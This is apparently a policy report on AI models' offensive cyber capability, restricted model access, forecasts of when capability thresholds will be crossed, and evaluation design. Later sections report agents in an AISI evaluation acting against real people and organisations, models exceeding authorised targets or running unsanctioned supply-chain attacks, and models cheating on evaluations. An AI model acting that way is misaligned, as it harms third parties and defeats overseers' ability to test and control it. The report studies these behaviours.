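Governments can also warn defenders. On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

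Haigh advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, keep a record of who owns the rest, and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He said they should take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. He also recommended watching continuously for intruders, using passkeys, protecting administrators' accounts, and rehearsing how to isolate and restore systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh admitted that none of this is new, but he thought it had become more urgent.

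Unlike everything the developers did, this advice works against any attacker with any model. But it depends on thousands of organisations doing what many have put off for years. Patching within hours is hard for a company that must first check whether an update will break its systems.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to the same test by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests. Those protections limit ordinary customers, but might not stop someone who stole the model or found a reliable jailbreak.

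### Whether the claims serve marketing

Sceptics suspect that companies announce that their models are dangerous to advertise how capable they are. Woodward and Rogoyski regard some of the announcements as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", sales tactics that work by alarming the customer. They argue that developers need enormous sums to train models and that none has a lasting technical advantage, so each has to keep looking like the leader. They also criticise press reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face. In their view, this shifts attention from human failures, such as running models with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment, to the supposed intentions of a machine.

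Developers have a commercial motive to exaggerate the danger of their models, so their unsupported claims deserve less weight, though the motive doesn't make them false. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network, and the Astra models exceeded AISI's forecast. Independent testers should have found much less than the companies claimed if the danger were mainly a sales story. Exaggeration is harder to rule out for individual claims that nobody outside the companies can check, such as the attacks on an unnamed browser and operating system.

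The companies also have a reason to understate their models' abilities. Under OpenAI's rule, a Critical finding brings heavier safeguards and possibly a halt, so a company in a hurry to release a model would rather not make one. OpenAI's pauses delayed its research at what it called "great cost". Pausing a training run sets a company back more than publishing a blog post does, which makes the August and September statements more credible. Restricted access is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company can also sell it as an exclusive product.

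### The system around the model

Riegler and colleagues make a different objection, arguing that an attack comes from a whole system, including the model, its prompts and the software that runs it, so withholding one model leaves most of the danger in place. They built a system for finding vulnerabilities around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. The full system found all nine weaknesses planted in a test program. When they removed the parts they had written by hand, which included a collection of exploits and a tool that confirms crashes, the same model triggered none of the weaknesses and pointed to the right line of code for two.

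The experiment is good evidence that a model's test score can include work that its supporting software did. It is weaker evidence about restricted models, because the flaws were planted in a known target and the hand-written parts did nearly all of the work. The result doesn't show how a small model would do against a browser with many unknown flaws.

On one test of 89 computing tasks, a single model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on its supporting software. AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better supporting software, used an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to find ten zero-days in a production browser. The search needed 192 graphics processors for a week, which a government could obtain but most criminals could not.

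In the same paper, Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge counted 40% as successes, but a researcher who read those answers found nothing in them that could be used to cause harm. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% as successes and the researcher counted 46%. Both models are old and only one person read the answers, though automated graders using a published rubric found the same large gap between the models. Estimating how much harm was prevented from a refusal rate like OpenAI's 91.5% therefore requires someone to check what the remaining answers contain.

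Attacks in the autumn of 2026 strengthened the objection. The NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September, and attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public did not stop them, because they did not need it.

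The model still matters when the rest of the system stays the same, as the gap between Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy shows. Restriction keeps that advantage from attackers who want to reach well-defended targets. Cheap frameworks have not yet been shown to reach such targets reliably. Riegler and colleagues call restriction necessary but insufficient, and want the law to require whoever builds the software around the model to assess the complete system.

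### How much time a restriction buys

Even a perfect restriction helps only until someone publishes an equally capable model without one. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models and estimated that open-weight models lag by about four months on short cyber tasks and almost seven months on a network range. In December, Haigh, citing AISI, put the lag at four to six months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Astra was released in September, so a lag of four to seven months would mean a comparable open model between January and April.

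Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, provides a check on these figures. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results a week later in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the 32-step range and completed it once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the range six or seven times in ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It never reached the top level, running its own code, which the best closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

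Kimi K3's lag behind the closed models depends on which of these results one uses. Its average on the range was about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, which came out a little over five months earlier. But its one complete attack came only about three months after the announcement that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range. In exploit writing, Kimi K3 had still not caught up with Mythos Preview, which had reached the top rung in results published in May. An open-weight model can cross a threshold for the first time well before it is as reliable as the closed models, so a defender who plans around average scores will expect the crossing too late.

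AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off, so the gap between Kimi K3 and what an ordinary customer can get from those models is smaller than the gap they measured. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't add better safeguards to their copies.

Restricting access to a model may also lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and they can't do this with a model they can't query. NDTV reports that OpenAI sees growing misuse, including attempts at distillation. The figure of four to seven months comes mostly from comparisons with models that were on general sale, so it may be too short for a model that only vetted partners can use, though nobody has yet measured this.

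The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders have a temporary advantage if they get the best tools first. Project Glasswing has had mixed results. Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws within weeks, but by November open-source maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the findings from Anthropic's scan, according to the company's probably incomplete count. Seven months had passed since the launch, as long as AISI's longest estimate. The delay clearly helped well-staffed software makers, but a few more months would have changed little for volunteers with a backlog without more people to write and check the fixes.

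The release of a capable open-weight model could also loosen the restrictions on closed ones. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, which is easy if that developer has published the weights.

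## Forecasting and testing for the next crossing

Developers and governments need time to prepare for a threshold crossing, so they have to forecast it. Few dated forecasts of AI cyber skill are old enough to score, and actual progress was faster than in most of those.

### The record so far

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to predict scores on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that the best models have since saturated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people's forecasts for the same benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an expert panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons on software tasks. The table also includes an expectation that Anthropic published in May 2026 and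 AISI's forecast for its Zero Energy range, which turned out to be wrong.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score in January 2026, statistical model | 66% | 82% at the end of 2025 | Trend |
| Best Cybench score at the end of 2025, survey median | 62% | 82% | Trend |
| First Cybench score of 90%, statistical model | December 2026 | Probably February 2026 | Trend |
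| Longest 80% software horizon by the end of 2026, median expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Trend, scatter and an old starting point |
| Models of Mythos Preview's level widely available, Anthropic | November 2026 to May 2027 | September 2026 or not yet, depending on the definition | Undefined threshold |
| Zero Energy solved by a model released in 2026, AISI | No | Yes, by GPT-6 Astra | Trend, and a threshold that was hard to locate |

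Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast in two steps. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time, using Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c × rating + d)))

They first tried the method on 38 older models, fitting it to the earlier ones and predicting the later ones. Its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to dates. The Cybench forecast missed by 16 points, but it looked eleven months ahead, while some of the trials covered as little as two months.

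The forecast had Cybench scores rising from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December. On that path they would have reached 82% around July, so the actual score of 82% came about six months early. Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card Anthropic published in February 2026, solved every puzzle Anthropic ran, about ten months before the forecast date for 90%. However, Anthropic left out five of the 40 puzzles, and the model would have scored 87.5% if it had failed all five.

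Later models beat the forecast by a wider margin than the 2025 result did, which suggests that the forecast's slope was wrong. If the 2025 result had been ordinary scatter, later models should have fallen back towards the forecast. Anthropic's corrected marking of Cybench may explain some of the wider margin. A likely cause of the error is that Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before the reasoning models. They had warned that progress might therefore be faster than they predicted.

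The 95% interval for the 90% mark ran from April 2026 to April 2029, so the true date was probably before the interval began. The interval came from resampling existing models, which shows how much the forecast depends on the particular models in the sample but can't account for a new way of training. The interval also left far more room for a late date than for an early one.

The survey respondents underestimated progress on Cybench by a similar amount, but for different reasons. They expected the top score to rise from 35% to 62%, and it rose to 82%. On the log-odds scale, where an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, the actual rise was 1.9 times as large as the expected one. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and thinks that some had not extrapolated the existing scores, while others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The same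 group was almost exactly right about tests of machine-learning research and mathematics, and overestimated progress on a programming test, so general caution about benchmarks doesn't explain the error.

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the group's staff predicted Cybench results particularly well compared with other forecasters. But each did worst on a benchmark where they overestimated progress. They may have been right about Cybench because they expected fast progress everywhere.

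### Forecasts of time horizons and wide availability

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. The recent trend was much faster, with a doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data. At that rate, the horizon would reach about six hours by then.

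On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even if it doubled every 4.2 months, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would not have reached that length until about the start of September. Mythos Preview was ahead of this projection partly because the 1.5-hour starting point was old. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting how METR would measure an existing model.

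*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that describes a 50% success rate, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best 80% horizon is now roughly seven to ten hours. That would be two to three times the experts' forecast for the end of the year, and close to the eight-hour horizon that the median expert gave only an even chance of arriving by 2030. The estimate is rough, partly because METR has added much longer tasks.

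Anthropic's expectation is harder to score because the company did not define its terms. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected "Mythos-level models" to become widely available in six to twelve months. Less than four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench and announced that the model would reach ChatGPT's paying customers within days. If "widely available" means that ordinary people can use a model this skilled, this happened sooner than Anthropic expected.

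But ordinary customers cannot easily use that skill, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse advanced cyber requests. If the expectation was about exploit writing that anyone can use, whether it comes true depends mostly on jailbreaks and open-weight models. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equal to Mythos Preview between August and November, but AISI cautioned that its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. On this stricter definition, the forecast period has only just begun.

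The survey that covered Cybench also included questions about OpenAI's own risk levels, and the answers show how forecasters can misjudge a threshold. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber level from low to medium in 2025, which it did. The median forecast for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was only 30%, but that rise also happened. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise a truly new threat. They may have been right, but a model could also meet OpenAI's rule by giving meaningful help to people with basic training. OpenAI then dropped another category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score the forecasts for it. Forecasters therefore need to read the developer's rule closely and allow for the developer changing it.

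### Why a doubling time is not enough

A doubling time gives the date when the trend will reach a threshold. A model above the trend can cross earlier, and each new release is another chance for that to happen. If each release has a 10% chance of landing far enough above the trend to cross, the chance that at least one of six releases crosses is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, even if the trend is still well below the threshold.

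In practice, each release's chance of crossing the threshold rises as the trend approaches it, because a smaller lead is enough. The next table assumes the trend reaches the threshold in month 12 and a leading model comes out every two months. In the "small scatter" column, releases vary around the trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. In the last column, nine releases in ten vary in the same way, and one in ten is eight months ahead of the trend.

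| Month | Lead needed to cross | Chance of a crossing so far, small scatter | Chance of a crossing so far, with occasional jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 8 months | 0% | 10% |
| 6 | 6 months | 0.1% | 19% |
| 8 | 4 months | 2% | 29% |
| 10 | 2 months | 18% | 46% |
| 12 | None | 59% | 76% |

The doubling time is the same in both columns, but by month 6 the chance of a crossing is one in a thousand without jumps and almost one in five with them. A government that needs six months to prepare would make very different decisions depending on which forecast it used.

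Nobody has good data on how often large jumps in cyber skill happen. If one of the last ten releases had shown such a jump, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45% per release, and the chance of at least one jump in the next six releases anywhere from 2% to 97%. Releases may also not be independent. If all six models rely on the same new training method, they may all jump or none may, in which case a 10% chance per release would mean only a 10% chance of any jump among the six.

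Measurement errors can also look like jumps. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's cyber lead. A forecaster who takes every high estimate at face value will overestimate how common jumps are. If measured leads have a standard deviation of five months, and independent measurement error has a standard deviation of four months, the models' real leads have a standard deviation of three months, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25).

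A forecast that includes jumps will be vague, but it is still better than a single date, which leaves out the possibility of a jump. A forecaster can show how much the forecast depends on the assumed jump rate by publishing results for several rates, such as 2%, 10% and 25% per release.

### Forecasting from partial success

Scores for partial progress can give warning before any model completes a task. For example, Opus 4.6's average on AISI's 32-step range implied a 22% chance of finishing under the chain formula, so a complete attack seemed likely soon. An analyst can turn partial scores into a forecast by fitting a trend to them, extending it to the next few releases, and using older results to estimate how often a model with a given partial score finishes.

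This works badly when one step is much harder than the others. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7's score showed that the V8 sandbox was the next obstacle, but not how long it would remain one.

Rare successes by an older model might also give warning of what the next one will do reliably, but results from SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, show the limits of this method. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so it evidently had almost no chance on many of them. Astra then solved 88.0% in a single attempt, which means it must have solved more than 60% of the tasks that Sol had missed four times in a row. Repeating the test with Sol would have given little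 warning that the next model could solve those tasks.

If no model can finish an attack, testers can also measure the success rate of each stage and multiply the rates. A model that gains a foothold 90% of the time, moves to the next machine 80% of the time and takes over the administrator's account 30% of the time should complete the whole attack in about 22% of attempts. The calculation also shows which stage to watch.

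The forecast for a long attack is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated pass rate for each step. If a model passes 95% of 320 observed steps, its true pass rate could reasonably be anywhere from 92.6% to 97.4%, and its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is then anywhere from 9% to 43%. Testing each stage from a clean start also misses how earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely, which makes the forecast too high, and misses the model's ability to go back and fix mistakes, which makes it too low. Finding out which effect is larger takes a few full-length runs, even if they all fail.

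### The European forecasting duty

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers for forecasts of this kind. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Cyber offence is one of the risks that signatories must assess. They divide each risk into tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and they may use surveys or joint forecasts.

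A probability distribution can allow for sudden jumps. But the code doesn't set an accuracy standard, and a developer could give a range so wide that it is almost certain to be right. Each signatory also defines its own tiers and forecasts only its own models, so the estimates may not show when the first model from any company will cross a given threshold. Outsiders could learn more if companies published their forecasts, used similar tiers and later reported the outcomes.

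Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that before testing a model, evaluators specify the attacker they have in mind, including technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang's main concern is open-weight models, which developers can't recall, but forecasters need the same details because models might make a skilled criminal group dangerous a year before they do the same for a beginner. Real attackers may not fit the chosen profile, so testers would need several.

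### Tests that are ready in advance

The tests that best measured Mythos Preview's exploit writing came out a month after the model. To be ready for the next jump, evaluators need tests that current models mostly fail. Some such tests already exist, including FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. According to Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, but neither solved any in the "Elite" group. That leaves many unsolved challenges for measuring a better model. AISI said in May that it was also adding active defences to its tests.

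The evidence on trends and jumps suggests how difficult a new test should be. Suppose a range takes five months to build and should stay unsolved for another year, even if a model arrives seven months ahead of the trend. Its builders have to aim at where the trend will be 24 months after they start. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the range needs attacks about 34 times as long as the best models can manage at the start. Builders who ignored jumps would make them only about 12 times as long.

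Such tests take a lot of expert time. If models can already manage attacks that would take a person 20 hours, one 34 times as long would take about four months of full-time work, so few experts could try it to confirm it is possible. Sorting tasks by difficulty reduces this problem, because models can solve the easier ones in the meantime. The sorting is only approximate, though, because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI models, and vice versa.

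Partial credit, which ExploitBench and AISI's older ranges already give, also makes a hard test useful before any model passes it. But each extra check takes work to build and gives models another chance to cheat, a serious concern because AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Partial credit can also exaggerate danger if a model collects easy points without getting much closer to a working attack. Testers can avoid this by publishing pass rates alongside partial scores.

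### Budgets, elicitation and retesting

Weak elicitation can distort a forecast as much as a jump can. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, while the best public set-up with the same model scored 62.2%. They forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026 with strong elicitation, but in January 2028 with their own simple set-up. For Cybench, the two forecast dates were only six months apart, probably because few people had yet tried to improve the set-up for that test.

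Recent models show more of their skill with large token budgets, but changing the budget makes new results hard to compare with old ones. AISI notes that raising the budget even changes how fast the best models seem to improve. Evaluators could run each model twice, with a small fixed budget to measure the trend and a large one to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold.

The generous runs take more money and staff time. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This is useful for averages, but it could stop too early to catch a rare success, because ten failures in a row can look stable even if the model succeeds 5% of the time.

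AISI's experience with Mythos Preview is a good reason to test several checkpoints and to repeat the hardest tests after release. If developers object that fully testing every checkpoint would slow down training, they could instead run a short set of hard tests automatically and bring in outside testers after any large improvement. Outside testers would still need to run some tests at times they choose, so that the developer doesn't decide alone when further testing is necessary.

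### Safety margins and precautions

A safety margin is the distance below a threshold at which a developer begins to act. It has to cover progress before the next test, the time needed to prepare safeguards, any ability that testers failed to bring out, and a possible jump. Suppose the first three each account for two months of progress and the jump accounts for seven, for a total margin of 13 months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a developer worried about 20-hour attacks would have to act when its models could manage about three hours.

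With a two-month allowance for jumps, the margin falls to eight months and the developer can wait until its models manage about six hours. That margin would be enough for most releases, but not for one that repeats Mythos Preview's seven-month lead. But if progress follows the trend, a 13-month margin restricts legitimate security work more than a year before the model is dangerous, and a competitor with a smaller margin may attract the customers who want to do that work.

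The EU code already requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must consider weak elicitation and later improvements, but they choose the size of the margin. Google already uses an alert threshold for a similar purpose. The calculation in months is based only on the evidence on trends and jumps, and developers would have to redo it whenever their estimates of either changed.

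Even with a margin, test results can be unclear, as they were in August, when OpenAI took precautions with Astra after only preliminary evaluations. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic said when it released Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold for weapons of mass destruction might soon be "difficult or impossible" under its current approach.

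If developers can never rule out a capability, precautions meant to last until it is ruled out will become permanent and apply to every new model. A developer could prevent this by stating in advance what result would end the precautions. For cyber, the condition might be that a team of experts with a generous budget fails to get the model to break through a set of hardened targets that people have shown can be broken. This result would not prove the model safe, but it would give the developer a reason to relax some restrictions, and outsiders could check that the developer had kept to its stated condition.

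### Outside testers and secure environments

Outside testers can use private tests that a developer has not trained on, and they have less reason to want a particular result. AISI, CAISI and Irregular already test models before or soon after release. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company can limit AISI's access. Irregular worked with OpenAI when it tested Astra. A guaranteed period of early access would make outside testing more reliable, but it would also delay releases and give more people access to a model before its safeguards are ready.

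Capability tests can cause harm, as the Hugging Face incident showed. In a separate incident during a routine AISI cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By October, AISI had tightened the security of its tests, but some work remained.

A model can stay within its limits in one test and break them in another, so testers cannot rely on its good behaviour to keep it inside a test. OpenAI built an evaluation that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond the authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on.

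Disconnecting a test from the internet gives stronger protection, and Mathur reports that AISI did this for Zero Energy. But an offline model can't look up documentation or download tools, as a real attacker could, so its score may be too low. Testers can restore some realism by putting copies of manuals, software packages and public exploit code inside the isolated network, though they then have to keep the copies up to date.
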